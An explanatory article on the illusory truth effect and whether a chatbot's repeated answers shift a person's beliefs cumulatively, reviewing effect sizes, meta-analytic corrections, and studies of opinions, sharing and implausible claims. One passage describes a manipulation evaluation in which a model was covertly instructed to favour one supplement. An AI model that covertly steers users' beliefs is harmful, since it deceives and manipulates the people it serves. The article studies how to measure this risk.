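# Repetition, the illusory truth effect and cumulative AI influence

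## What does it mean to say that repetition makes AI influence cumulative?

The illusory truth effect is the tendency to judge a repeated statement truer than a comparable new one. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, mostly with lists of trivia, and they often cite it to explain why advertising and propaganda work. Conversational AI is a new setting for the effect because many people now ask the same system many questions, and it will probably answer a given question much the same way next week as it does today.

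Suppose someone who sleeps badly has heard that magnesium tablets help, a claim on which experts disagree. Every few days they ask the same chatbot about it. The wording varies, but the conclusion is always that magnesium probably helps a little and is worth a try. Each answer has little effect on them. After two months they have read about twenty answers, and the combined effect might be twenty times that of one answer, hardly more than that of one, or something in between.

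Some researchers expect the total to be large. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, warn that "even subtle effects can lead to large accumulative changes with time". Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. One message or one conversation from an AI system moves a person's belief a little.
2. The same person consults the same system many times and gets a similar answer each time.
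3. Meeting a claim again makes it seem truer.
4. So the total change in belief may be much larger than any experiment with a single message or conversation can show.

There is good evidence that one conversation can change people's views. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had AI models argue with UK adults about political issues. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted agreement by 8.34 points on a 100-point scale. The chatbot in the magnesium case has no instruction to persuade, so its per-message effect (the average change in belief that one message or conversation causes) is probably smaller, though there is no particular reason to think it is zero.

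The premise about repeated consultation is plausible but less well documented. Teng and colleagues cite an estimate of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users and note that people increasingly rely on chatbots for advice, including on health. But the argument depends on how often each person returns to the same question, which the number of users doesn't show. The premise about repetition comes from psychology laboratory studies, most of which didn't involve AI. The conclusion is an inference from these premises. No known experiment has given people one claim from one AI system over several weeks while holding everything else fixed.

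The word "large" is also ambiguous. In their warning, Teng and colleagues mention both billions of users and the passage of time. A tiny shift in a billion people could swing an election or change how many people take a vaccine, even if each person's belief shifted only once. That influence comes from scale and needs no repetition, whereas the cumulative argument is about how one person's beliefs change over repeated use.

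### Three things that "repeated influence" can mean

The twenty answers about magnesium could work on their reader in at least three ways, which are easy to run together.

When an AI repeats a claim without adding anything new, the only difference is that the reader has seen it before. If the reader then believes it more, familiarity is the likely reason.

Sometimes the assistant gives *new arguments for the same position*. Monday's answer might mention a small clinical trial, and Thursday's might explain what magnesium does in the nervous system. Someone who grows more convinced with each answer is responding to more evidence, or to what looks like more evidence, and that may be reasonable. Hackenburg and colleagues compared persuasion strategies within single conversations and found that each additional piece of information a strategy brought in was associated with about 0.30 points more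 persuasion. This is a correlation across a handful of strategies, in conversations that averaged nine minutes, so it is weak evidence about effects over weeks. But it does concern new information, which a bare restatement doesn't offer.

Influence can also accumulate through growing trust in the source. If the chatbot has meanwhile been right about a tax form and a recipe, the reader may give its tenth answer on magnesium more weight than its first. Familiarity and new arguments each strengthen one belief, whereas trust changes how much influence every later message has, on magnesium and on everything else. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) provides a dataset that tracks trust separately from opinion. For the study, 770 Italian adults talked to the same model about the same topic once a week for four weeks. They filled in a trust questionnaire before each conversation and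 reported afterwards how far it had changed their views.

The illusory truth effect concerns only repetition of the same claim. It gives no reason to expect that a tenth new argument will persuade anyone, or that people will come to trust a system because they use it. In ordinary use, all three happen together. By the time a chatbot restates its verdict and adds a reason, the user is also used to taking its advice, so a rise in the user's belief could come from any of the three.

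Familiarity and trust may be linked. Psychologists have long known that familiarity makes people like a thing more or think it more important, which they call the "mere exposure effect". *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) points out that most illusory-truth studies never check whether repetition raises only truth ratings or ratings of every sort. If it raises every sort, repetition might also make a source more likeable, and people might then trust it somewhat more. This is speculation, and an experiment that collects only truth ratings cannot settle it.

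### The two-phase experiment

*A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* (Henderson, Westwood and Simons, 2021) describes the standard procedure that produces the evidence on familiarity. In the exposure phase, participants read or hear a set of statements, normally trivia. In the test phase, which may come minutes or months later, they judge the truth of a list of statements, typically half old and half new. If they rate the old statements as truer on average, the difference is the illusory truth effect.

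In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) give "The gestation period of a giraffe is 425 days" as a typical test statement. It was chosen because most people don't know whether it is true, whereas a participant who knows the answer can simply report it. During the exposure phase, Hassan and Barber showed participants each statement for four seconds and asked how interesting it was. A week later, the participants rated the truth of 50 statements they had seen and 50 new ones.

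Hassan and Barber rotated the statements, so that the giraffe sentence was old for some participants and new for others. Any difference in how believable the statements were to begin with therefore cancels out, leaving the effect of having seen them before.

All of their statements were true. "Illusory" describes the grounds for judging a statement true, because having seen it on a screen last week is no evidence that it is correct, even if it is.

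The finding goes back to Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*. On three occasions, two weeks apart, they asked students to rate how certain they were that each of 60 plausible statements was true or false. Some statements appeared all three times and others did not. Hassan and Barber recount that the statements included the true one that lithium is the lightest of all metals and the false one that the capybara is the largest of the marsupials (it is a rodent). Others were closer to social beliefs, such as the false statement "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies", which is quoted in *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a later paper on repetition and opinions. Ratings of the repeated statements went up, whether they were true or false, while ratings of the others stayed the same. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino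 concluded that people judge whether a plausible statement is true partly by how often they have met it.

In the 1977 study, the students rated truth in every session, so exposure and test were not separate. This made it possible to compare a statement's later rating with its earlier one, or to compare repeated statements with new ones. Henderson and colleagues note that later studies have used either comparison. The case of the person with the magnesium question is more like the first, because that person has no matched set of unfamiliar claims to serve as a baseline.

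The 1977 study is also fairly similar to repeated consultation in its timing, with encounters spread over a month. But the students were given statements from a list, with no adviser to trust and no reasons to weigh, so the study isolates the effect of familiarity well but doesn't resemble a conversation much.

### How to read an effect size

Laboratories use different rating scales, so a gap in raw points means little outside the study that produced it. Researchers therefore divide the gap by a standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance between an individual score and the average. The result is an effect size, usually written d or g (g includes a slight correction for small samples).

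In Hassan and Barber's first experiment, 51 participants rated statements on a scale from 1 (not truthful) to 6 (very truthful). New statements received an average rating of 3.76, and repeated ones 4.49.

- The gap is 4.49 − 3.76 = 0.73 points.
- The standard deviations were 0.67 for new statements and 0.60 for repeated ones, which combine to about 0.64.
- Dividing, 0.73 / 0.64 ≈ 1.15.

So the gap was slightly larger than the typical spread between people. Hassan and Barber themselves report d = 1.00. Because the same participants rated both kinds of statement, one can also compute a gap for each person and divide the average gap by the spread of those gaps, which was about 0.73 here. Both calculations are legitimate, so a 1.15 in one paper and a 1.00 in another may come from identical data.

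The effect size is near 1 partly because it was calculated by dividing by a small standard deviation. The standard deviations above describe each person's average over 50 statements, and such averages vary much less than single ratings do. Participants' ratings of repeated statements moved from a little above the middle of the scale to somewhat further above it, so they did not become certain of anything. The typical effect is also smaller. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) puts the average at g = 0.37, which with a standard deviation of 0.64 would be about a quarter of a point on the six-point scale.

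These figures cannot be used directly in the cumulative argument because they measure different things. A persuasion experiment compares people who heard a case for a position with people who heard none, while an illusory-truth experiment compares two statements that nobody argued for. There is no obvious way to add the persuasion effect of 8.34 points to the illusory-truth effect of 0.37 standard deviations.

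### Why the answer matters for measuring manipulation risk

AI developers have begun to test how far their models can manipulate people, usually in a single sitting. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The health version of the test resembles the magnesium case. Participants picked a concern such as sleep, read about two invented supplements, one more effective and the other with less risk of side effects, and marked their preference on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then chatted with a model covertly instructed to favour one supplement, while a control group read cards that favoured the same one. Afterwards everyone marked their preference again and could give up part of a bonus payment for what they believed was a trial supply.

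Of the three domains tested, the model was least effective in health, but how reassuring this is depends on whether effects add up over repeated conversations. If they do, a shift too small to worry about in one sitting could become serious over a few months of ordinary use, and the single-sitting test would understate the danger. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), another manipulation study, acknowledges a related gap. It recorded its 1,035 participants' beliefs immediately after one interaction and did not check whether the shifts lasted for hours, days or weeks.

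The opposite mistake is to multiply the effect of one conversation by the number of conversations. At 8.34 points each, twelve conversations held three days apart would move a person from complete disagreement to complete agreement on the 100-point scale in about five weeks. Surely either later conversations add less than the first, or part of the effect wears off in between, or both. Still, a risk estimate that could be anywhere from 8 to 100 points is not much use to anyone deciding whether to release a model.

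Testers also use "cumulative" to describe changes in a model's output over a conversation. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) argues that single-turn tests miss harm that develops over a conversation, and finds that models deliberately altered to behave harmfully became less safe after the second turn. A person's belief could grow stronger even if the output never changed, and the magnesium case assumes that the output hardly changes.

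Psychologists were arguing about whether small effects matter well before chatbots existed. *Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term* (2026) traces the idea that small effects accumulate to a classic 1985 argument by Abelson. Funder and Ozer (2019) defend a version of it. They argue that a correlation of 0.05 (on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) explains very little about any single event but could have real consequences before very long. However, *Not all effects are indispensable* warns that researchers who used to dismiss small effects automatically may now accept them all just as uncritically, and asks them to consider what might counteract an effect as well as what might amplify it. *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?* argues that anyone who claims a small effect is important must give evidence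 or at least a falsifiable line of reasoning, because otherwise the same defence would apply to every published small effect.

That seems the right standard for AI influence too. Showing that people frequently use chatbots does not meet it. A falsifiable argument would need estimates of how much a twentieth answer adds after the first nineteen, and how much of their effect remains by then. It would also have to account for opposing influences, such as a doctor who disagrees or three weeks of taking magnesium tablets without sleeping better.

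## How much truer does a repeated claim seem?

Ye and colleagues found an average illusory truth effect of g = 0.37 in a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies). The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of averages that would fit the data, is 0.30 to 0.44. The analysis covers 366 effect sizes from 182 studies published between 1977 and 2025, with 31,184 participants.

With an effect of 0.37, one participant's average rating of repeated statements would be higher than another participant's average rating of new ones about 60% of the time, compared with about half the time if repetition had no effect.

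The figure of 0.37 covers only a single repetition, because Ye and colleagues excluded every study in which participants encountered a statement two or more times before the test phase. It is a reasonable first guess at what familiarity adds when someone reads their second answer about magnesium, but it doesn't directly apply to the twentieth.

### How a correction took the average from 0.57 to 0.37

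Without correcting for bias, Ye and colleagues get an average effect of 0.57, with an interval from 0.51 to 0.64. The correction removes about a third of that effect, so it matters whether the correction is sound.

Publication bias could make the effect look larger than it is. A study with twenty participants can find a big effect, or none at all, by chance. If researchers publish only the big effects, the small studies that reach print will exaggerate the true effect. Large studies suffer less from this because chance moves their results less. There was already some reason to suspect publication bias, because Ye and colleagues point out that 96% of the studies in the systematic map by Henderson and colleagues reported statistically significant results. That figure alone may be weak evidence, though, since the studies in the meta-analysis had about 170 participants on average, which is enough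 to detect an average-sized effect nearly every time.

A funnel plot gives better evidence. It shows each effect size on the horizontal axis and its precision on the vertical axis, with the most precise studies at the top. If no results are missing, the points form an upside-down funnel, because small studies scatter widely but evenly on both sides of the average. Ye and colleagues got a lopsided funnel. Most of the imprecise studies lay to the right, where results are significant, and few lay in the neighbouring region just short of significance, where one would expect similar studies. A test of whether effect size depends on precision gave t = 9.77, and any value above about 2 would count as evidence of asymmetry.

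They then applied a correction known as PEESE, which in simplified form fits this equation to the studies:

effect size = b₀ + b₁ × (standard error)²

The standard error measures how imprecise a study is, and it shrinks as the sample grows. If small studies give inflated estimates, b₁ is positive. The corrected estimate is b₀, the effect the equation predicts for an imaginary study so large that its standard error is zero. Here b₀ is 0.37.

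Ye and colleagues added this step only after peer review. In the reviewers' reports, which the journal published as a *Peer Review File*, a statistical reviewer warned that the first version made no such adjustment and that its estimates were probably inflated.

The correction treats any link between precision and effect size as bias, but small studies might find larger effects for a good reason, for instance if they more often use trivia while large ones use news headlines. In that case, the correction would subtract a real difference. Ye and colleagues also warn that PEESE becomes less accurate when studies differ a lot, as these do. The true average could therefore lie outside the interval from 0.30 to 0.44, though it seems very unlikely to be near zero.

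Missing data in the original reports mattered less. The reports omitted standard deviations for 136 of the effect sizes and the correlation between people's ratings of repeated and new statements for 282. Ye and colleagues filled in typical values from other studies. When they used the most extreme values instead, the corrected averages were between 0.35 and 0.44.

The previous meta-analysis, *The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010), pooled 51 studies and measured the effect in two ways. According to Ye and colleagues, it found d = 0.53 when comparing repeated statements with new ones in the test phase, and d = 0.39 when comparing a statement's later rating with its own first rating. Ye and colleagues used only the comparison with new statements, and their uncorrected estimate of 0.57 is close to the older 0.53. Most of the difference between 0.53 and their corrected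 estimate of 0.37 therefore probably comes from the correction, so it is not good evidence that the effect has shrunk since 2010.

### Trivia, headlines and the spread around the average

Results vary widely around the average effect of 0.37. After allowing for chance, Ye and colleagues estimate that the variance of the true effects is 0.071 within studies and 0.131 between studies. The total is 0.202, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.45, larger than the average itself. If the true effects follow a bell curve, roughly two thirds of them lie between −0.08 and 0.82, and about one in five is below zero, which means that repetition made statements seem *less* true.

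Some of this spread comes from 40 of the 366 estimates, in which participants had a cue that the statement was false when they first encountered it. The average effect in those estimates is slightly negative. Some of the spread may also be an artefact of dividing by standard deviations that differ between studies. But all the study features that Ye and colleagues coded account for only about 37% of the variance between studies.

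These are the averages for the features most relevant to ordinary use:

| What varied between studies | Average g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia and other plain statements | 0.41 | 0.33 to 0.48 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.34 |
| Opinions and marketing claims | 0.47 | 0.20 to 0.73 |
| True statements | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.56 |
| False statements | 0.33 | 0.23 to 0.42 |
| Online experiment | 0.40 | 0.32 to 0.48 |
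| Face-to-face experiment | 0.31 | 0.20 to 0.43 |
| Written statements | 0.38 | 0.31 to 0.46 |
| Spoken statements | 0.30 | 0.12 to 0.48 |

After Ye and colleagues accounted for the studies' other features, the only reliable difference here was between plain statements and headlines. The gaps between true and false statements, online and face-to-face experiments, and written and spoken statements could be due to chance. That makes it easier to apply the results to chatbots, which people use on screens and increasingly by voice, and which mix true claims with false ones. But almost all the studies come from Europe and North America, and many chatbot users live elsewhere.

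Ye and colleagues suggest two reasons why headlines show a smaller effect. Researchers usually choose trivia that participants can't judge from knowledge, but many headline studies didn't select their items this way. A headline that looks like a social media post may also make readers wary.

If that is right, a chatbot's answer about magnesium is probably more like trivia than a headline. Someone who asks the question doesn't know the answer, and the reply comes in plain declarative sentences that don't look like a viral post. The effect might be smaller when people ask about politics or the news, where they often already have an opinion. This is a guess by analogy, because participants in the standard experiment read whatever the experimenter shows them and haven't asked for the information.

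### What the comparison with new statements adds

In nearly all of these experiments, each participant rates a mixture of repeated and new statements. Just five of the 366 estimates come from between-participant designs, where one group rates only repeated statements and another rates only new ones. Their average is 0.17, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.61, which is compatible with no effect, a modest effect in the opposite direction, or an effect well above 0.37.

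The mixture matters, perhaps because a familiar statement stands out mainly when the statements around it are unfamiliar. The new statements may also seem less true by contrast. The 0.73-point gap in Hassan and Barber's first experiment, for instance, could reflect higher ratings for repeated statements, lower ratings for new ones, or both. If the contrast lowered the ratings of new statements, repetition raised belief by less than 0.73 points.

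In the older meta-analysis, Dechêne and colleagues found that a statement's gain over its own first rating (0.39) was smaller than the gap between repeated and new statements (0.53). Only the gap can include a drop in the ratings of new statements, so taken at face value, the difference would mean that about a quarter of the usual gap is contrast. But measuring the gain requires a truth rating at the first encounter, and asking for one seems to weaken the effect of repetition, so 0.39 may be low for that reason instead.

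The reviewers in the *Peer Review File* raised the same problem. They wrote that the effect is larger when people judge a mix of old and new claims, citing a 2009 experiment by Dechêne and colleagues, and asked for a comparison of the two designs. Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between them, but conceded that five estimates give very little power to detect one.

Someone who asks a chatbot about magnesium reads the answer and closes the window, without rating claims side by side. One answer often mixes familiar and unfamiliar claims, so there may still be a little contrast, but it seems safer to treat 0.37 as somewhat too high for this situation. How much too high is unknown, and a few large between-participant experiments would do more to settle that than many more of the usual kind.

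### Opinions

Ye and colleagues included only studies that asked people whether statements were true, and excluded those that asked about agreement or belief. Their average therefore can't show whether repetition changes what people favour or do. The evidence on those questions comes from individual studies, which are fewer than the confident tone of some of the literature suggests.

By one count, about 55 articles cite a 1989 study by Arkes, Hackett and Boehm as evidence that repetition makes social and political opinions seem truer, but the relevant result in that study was not statistically significant. In *That's just like, your opinion, man*, Riesthuis and Woods ran three new experiments with 552 participants in total. The statements included general opinions, such as "The refrigerator was the greatest invention of the 1700s", and political ones, such as "The death penalty is one of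 the best deterrents for violent crime". Participants read some of the statements, played Tetris for five minutes, and then rated the truth of these and new ones on a seven-point scale.

In the first two experiments, participants began by sorting each statement as fact or opinion, and repetition then had no effect on how true the opinions seemed. General opinions averaged 3.93 when repeated and 3.99 when new in the first experiment, and 4.39 and 4.46 in the second. Political opinions, which appeared only in the second, averaged 4.18 when repeated and 4.14 when new. In the third experiment, participants sorted the same statements by topic instead (sports, geography and so on), and repeated opinions seemed truer than new ones. General opinions averaged 4.79 when repeated and 4.67 when new, and political opinions averaged 4.83 and 4.71.

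That is a gain of 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. Before running the experiments, Riesthuis and Woods had set 0.2 points as the smallest difference worth caring about, partly because small effects might accumulate when people repost a claim. The observed gain is below that threshold, although the data don't rule out a true effect of 0.2.

The evidence that sorting made the difference is also weaker than it looks. For political opinions, the effect of repetition was 0.04 points with one sorting task and 0.12 with the other, and a difference of 0.08 between two separate samples could easily be noise. The design is flawed too, because Riesthuis and Woods repeated the same nine statements of each type for everyone, whereas Hassan and Barber rotated theirs. If those nine were slightly more believable than the new ones, the result would look like an effect of repetition. Riesthuis and Woods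 guarded against this for the political opinions with a pilot study, in which the two sets got almost identical ratings, but they report no such check for the general statements.

### Claims that people have reason to reject

Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, tested whether repetition also works on claims that go against what people already think. They recruited Americans online and kept for their main analyses only those who accepted climate science, 47 in the first experiment and 110 in the second. Participants read some claims typical of climate scientists, some typical of climate sceptics, and some about the weather, for eight seconds each. Fifteen minutes later they rated repeated and new claims on a six-point scale.

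Truth ratings for the sceptical claims rose from 2.88 when new to 3.37 when repeated in the first experiment, and from 3.18 to 3.78 in the second. Ratings for claims on the scientists' side rose somewhat more, but the difference between the two increases was not significant. Even the 36 people in the second experiment who scored as "Alarmed" about climate change on a standard survey rated sceptical claims at 2.97 when new and 3.50 when repeated.

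An increase of half a point or more is large for one earlier reading. In the second experiment, a repeated sceptical claim got a slightly higher rating than a new claim from the scientists' side (3.78 against 3.70). That comparison is weak evidence because each person rated only two repeated sceptical claims and two new ones. Jiang and colleagues also excluded many participants, mostly for failing a check against bots or looking up the answers. Of the 197 people who completed the second experiment, 120 remained before Jiang and colleagues further restricted the sample to those who accept climate science.

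The effect is much bigger than the 0.12 points for political opinions. One likely reason is that these were factual claims about a political subject, which people can find more plausible without changing their position on it. In the first experiment, half of the sceptical claims were true. Someone who accepts that human activity is warming the planet can come to believe a true fact that sceptics cite without changing their view of climate change.

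The experiments can't show whether repetition changed participants' attitudes to climate science. Participants reported those attitudes before they read any of the claims. Those in the second experiment also answered a short survey about climate change at the end, but by then they had all seen repeated and new claims from both sides, so there was no group without repetition to compare them with.

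### Willingness to share

Sharing a claim is closer to action than rating its truth. In *The illusory truth effect leads to the spread of misinformation*, Vellani, Zheng and colleagues (2023) showed 160 people 30 health statements, half true and half false, for six seconds each. One was "For better health, one needs to remove sugar entirely from one's diet". Participants then saw those 30 statements and 30 new ones, and rated on a 100-point scale how much they wanted to share each one with people who might do a similar task the next day. They also rated how true each statement was, in a separate block before or after the sharing block.

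Perceived truth rose from 56.8 for new statements to 60.5 for repeated ones, and willingness to share rose from 38.8 to 41.0. A second experiment, with 100 participants, used general knowledge statements, a six-point scale and an imaginary Twitter account. Perceived truth rose from 3.75 to 3.97 and willingness to share from 2.30 to 2.43. In both experiments, the rise in willingness to share was about 60% of the rise in perceived truth. That percentage is only a rough guide because the two scales measure different things, but it suggests that some of the effect on belief doesn't carry over to the intention to share.

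Repetition also mattered far less than whether a statement was true. In the health experiment, people's willingness to share averaged 53 for true statements and 27 for false ones. Repetition added about two points to each, so it gave falsehoods no advantage over truths. It would help misinformation spread only if people came across false claims more often than true ones.

Vellani and colleagues also asked why people were more willing to share claims they had seen before. When they took each person's truth ratings into account, repetition no longer had a reliable effect on sharing. This fits their explanation that people share repeated claims because they believe them more, but it doesn't prove it. The same people gave both ratings in one session, and someone who has just said they would share a claim may then call it true to be consistent.

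The title of Vellani and colleagues' article is stronger than its evidence, because nobody in either experiment posted anything. They asked participants to imagine running an account about general knowledge, partly because people might have shared none of the statements on their own accounts. They also avoided politics, where the few earlier studies of repetition and sharing had given mixed results.

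### Between a rating and a decision

A higher truth rating does not show that a person's attitude, vote or actions have changed. None of these experiments measured what people went on to do, and the one that came closest asked only about intentions. Repetition may also change behaviour, but these experiments don't show that it does.

Small shifts in belief may matter because decisions often have a threshold. Riesthuis and Woods point out that when people rate a statement near the middle of the scale, a shift of 0.2 points can be enough to move it to the "true" side. With the average gain of about a quarter of a point on a six-point scale, someone who rates a claim about magnesium at 3.4 would end up at 3.65, just past the midpoint, and might buy the tablets. Someone who starts at 2 would end up at 2.25 and almost certainly wouldn't. How much a quarter of a point matters therefore depends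 on how many people start near the threshold and on where the threshold is, which is presumably lower for a cheap tablet than for a vote or medical treatment.

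## Why does repetition work, and does knowing better stop it?

Reading a sentence a second time gives people no new evidence, yet they rate it as more true. Psychologists explain this in several ways. For someone who keeps asking a chatbot about magnesium, the explanations differ on whether the effect should fade or grow after the last answer, and whether it should stop once the person learns the facts.

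### Ease, familiarity, forgotten sources and coherence

The most popular explanation is processing fluency, meaning how easy a statement feels to take in. People read a sentence more easily the second time and mistake that ease for a sign that the sentence is right. If so, other ways of making a sentence easier to read should also make it seem truer. Reber and Schwarz (1999) reported this effect for statements printed in easy-to-read colours. But Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, note that experiments with visual contrast have had mixed results, while repetition works very reliably. Contrast may affect ease of reading less than repetition does. If not, repetition must do more than make reading easier.

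Hassan and Barber explain that ease and truth often go together in the real world, so people learn to treat ease as a sign of truth. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing* suggests that the two go together because people tend to choose trustworthy company and reliable newspapers, which makes a claim they have met before a little more likely to be true than one they haven't. The habit misleads them when a source repeats claims for reasons unrelated to truth, as advertisers may.

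If people learn how to interpret how easily they process a statement, their interpretation should change with the situation. Corneille, Mierop and Unkelbach (2020), in *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information*, found that people were also more likely to think a statement had circulated as fake news on social media if they had seen it before. So familiarity can count for or against a claim, depending on what people are trying to judge.

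A second explanation is that people believe a repeated statement because they recognize it, or because it feels vaguely familiar. Believing that one has seen the statement before may matter more than actually having seen it (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021, *The Trajectory of Truth*). This resembles the fluency explanation, but the two make different predictions about what happens when people notice the repetition. Noticing should strengthen the effect if recognition drives it, but may weaken it if fluency does, because people can attribute the ease of reading the statement to having just read it.

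According to the source dissociation account, people remember a claim but forget where it came from. The person with the magnesium question might recall in March that magnesium helps with sleep, forget that a chatbot told them so in January, and credit the claim to a doctor. *Illusions of knowledge due to mere repetition* (2024) tested something close to this in four experiments with 773 people. The experimenters asked participants whether they had known trivia statements before the study, not whether the statements were true. The Debrief's *Repetition Creates False Memories* reports that repetition gave people false memories of having already known the statements. People evidently can lose track of where a claim came from, even within an experiment, but that doesn't show that losing track makes the claim seem truer.

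According to the referential theory that Unkelbach and Rom proposed in 2017, a statement seems true if it calls up many related pieces of stored information, or "references", and they cohere. Repetition makes it seem truer by adding coherent links. The sentence about magnesium might connect with things the reader half remembers about muscles and relaxation. "Elephants run faster than cheetahs" also calls up many references, but they conflict with the sentence, so repeating it should have little effect. An explanation based on fluency alone doesn't predict this.

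Source dissociation predicts that the effect grows over time, as people forget where they read something, whereas fluency, familiarity and recognition predict that it shrinks. Henderson, Simons and Barr analysed data from 567 people who rated statements immediately, a day, a week and a month after the exposure phase, and found that the effect shrank as the delay grew. Forgetting the source therefore can't be the main cause, at least for trivia, though it may offset some of the fading. The study was not designed to separate the explanations any further, and earlier comparisons of short and long delays had conflicted. One found no effect after ten minutes and a clear one after a week, while another found a larger effect after a few minutes than after a week.

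*Illusory implications* contrasts the fluency and familiarity accounts with a more radical proposal by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert that people believe any idea by default when they first entertain it, and must then make an effort to *un*believe it. If Gilbert is right, participants acquire a belief during the exposure phase, whereas on the fluency account they may acquire only a feeling of ease that raises their rating when someone asks. This difference would matter for cumulative influence because people can draw conclusions from a belief, while a feeling of ease may have no effect beyond the rating.

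These explanations are compatible, and several of the processes probably operate at once. Most experiments in the rest of this section test whether repetition can outweigh what people know, and aren't designed to separate the processes.

### Falsehoods that people know to be false

For decades researchers assumed that repetition couldn't sway people who already knew whether a statement was true. In their 2010 meta-analysis, Dechêne and colleagues described ambiguity as the only apparent constraint on the effect. On this view, people had to be unsure whether a statement was true, because otherwise they would rely on what they knew. Few researchers had tested this, since they mostly used obscure trivia.

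In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) tested whether knowledge prevents this effect, using statements such as "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth" (the Pacific is). In their first experiment, half of the statements concerned facts that most people know, according to published norms, and half concerned facts that few people know. After the usual exposure and test phases, participants took a knowledge check. Repetition raised truth ratings for both kinds of statement, even when the participant later gave the right answer in the knowledge check. Fazio, Rand and Pennycook later gave the example of people who knew that the one-eyed giant of Greek myth is a cyclops but still found "The Minotaur is the legendary one-eyed giant" truer if they had read it twice.

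In the second experiment, participants answered only "true" or "false", so researchers could compare mathematical models of how people decide. *A Simple Method for Comparing Complex Models*, which reanalyses data from 39 of the participants, reports that half of the 176 statements were true, half were probably known and half were repeated. In the model that best fit the answers, people sometimes rely on fluency without consulting their knowledge, which Fazio and colleagues called "knowledge neglect".

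By Schmidt and Heck's count, more than 800 later works cite the paper. In *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, Bowes and Fazio (2026) still include statements that contradict prior knowledge among the cases where the effect occurs.

However, this depends on what "know" means. Shechter and Klauer (2025), in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, note that the 2015 study counted a false statement as known if as few as 60% of an earlier group had got it right. The check of each person's own knowledge was stricter, but it was easier than the main task because it showed people the right answer. Someone who would readily pick "Pacific" over "Atlantic" may still accept the sentence about the Atlantic when they read it alone. That weakens the claim that people overrode knowledge they had in mind, but the result is no less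 relevant to ordinary life, because a chatbot's wrong answer rarely appears beside the right one.

### Claims that almost nobody believes

Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018), in *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News*, tested whether repetition works on claims so absurd that people know they are false. Seeing a fake headline earlier made it seem more accurate, but earlier exposure had no effect on statements like "The Earth is a perfect square". They concluded that extreme implausibility stops the effect, but that even a little plausibility is enough for it to occur.

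A year later, two of the three researchers gave a different interpretation. Fazio, Rand and Pennycook (2019) argued that repetition might raise belief in absurd claims as much as in any other claim, without the increase showing up in people's answers. Their argument is easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose each statement has some inner plausibility p, and that what a person feels on reading it varies around p along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. The person answers "true" if the feeling exceeds 0.5. Repetition adds a fixed boost f to the plausibility. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, write this as a formula:

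probability of answering "true" = Φ((p + f − 0.5) / 0.5)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Take a boost of 0.1:

- A claim that could go either way has p = 0.5. When new, Φ(0) = 50% of people call it true. After repetition, Φ(0.2) ≈ 58% do.
- An absurd claim might have p = −0.5. When new, Φ(−2) ≈ 2.3% call it true. After repetition, Φ(−1.8) ≈ 3.6% do.

The same inner boost produces a rise of 8 percentage points in one case and about 1 in the other. The smaller rise would be easy to miss in a small experiment.

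If repetition boosts belief equally for every claim, its visible effect should be largest for statements that about half of people call true, whereas if it works better on plausible claims, the effect should peak at statements that more people call true. Fazio, Rand and Pennycook tested this with about 500 people and 80 statements, ranging from the absurd to the obvious. The effect peaked at statements that 53% of people called true, with a confidence interval of 49% to 59%. This is consistent with an equal boost, but repetition could still work somewhat better on plausible claims. They also averaged over people, so a statement classed as implausible was still believable to some participants.

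Aktepe and Heck fitted the formula directly to these data and those from another study. They found that a constant boost could account for the pattern, but they warn against reading too much into the word "equal". Whether repetition affects all claims equally depends on the scale. The effect may be constant on the inner scale but smaller at the extremes when measured in percentages, and both descriptions fit the same answers. The percentages matter more for predicting what people will say tomorrow, but the inner scale could matter a great deal for how the effect accumulates. If every further repetition added another 0.1, ten of them would take the absurd claim from 2% to 50%.

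The one experiment that repeated absurd claims several times found only a small effect. Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille (2022), in *Is Earth a Perfect Square?*, used 16 statements that at most a fifth of people had called true in earlier research, including the one about elephants and cheetahs. Their 232 American participants saw half of the statements five times each, then rated all 16 on a scale from −50 (definitely false) to 50 (definitely true). New statements averaged −43.6 and repeated ones −41.2. This difference of 2.4 points on a 100-point scale was statistically reliable (d = 0.28), so absurdity doesn't block the effect completely, but people still thought the repeated statements were plainly false.

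Only 53% of participants gave repeated statements higher ratings, while 19% showed no difference and 28% rated repeated statements *lower*. Lacassagne and colleagues suggest that some people may have taken familiarity as a sign of falsehood, which would fit the fake-news result of Corneille, Mierop and Unkelbach. They also report that the average difference for the 28% was significantly below zero, but this is circular because they had selected those people for having negative differences. With eight statements in each condition, a fair number of people would get a negative difference by chance even if repetition affected everyone slightly in the same direction. The 19% gave ratings averaging −49.7 in both conditions, so near the end of the slider that the scale could hardly have recorded a difference.

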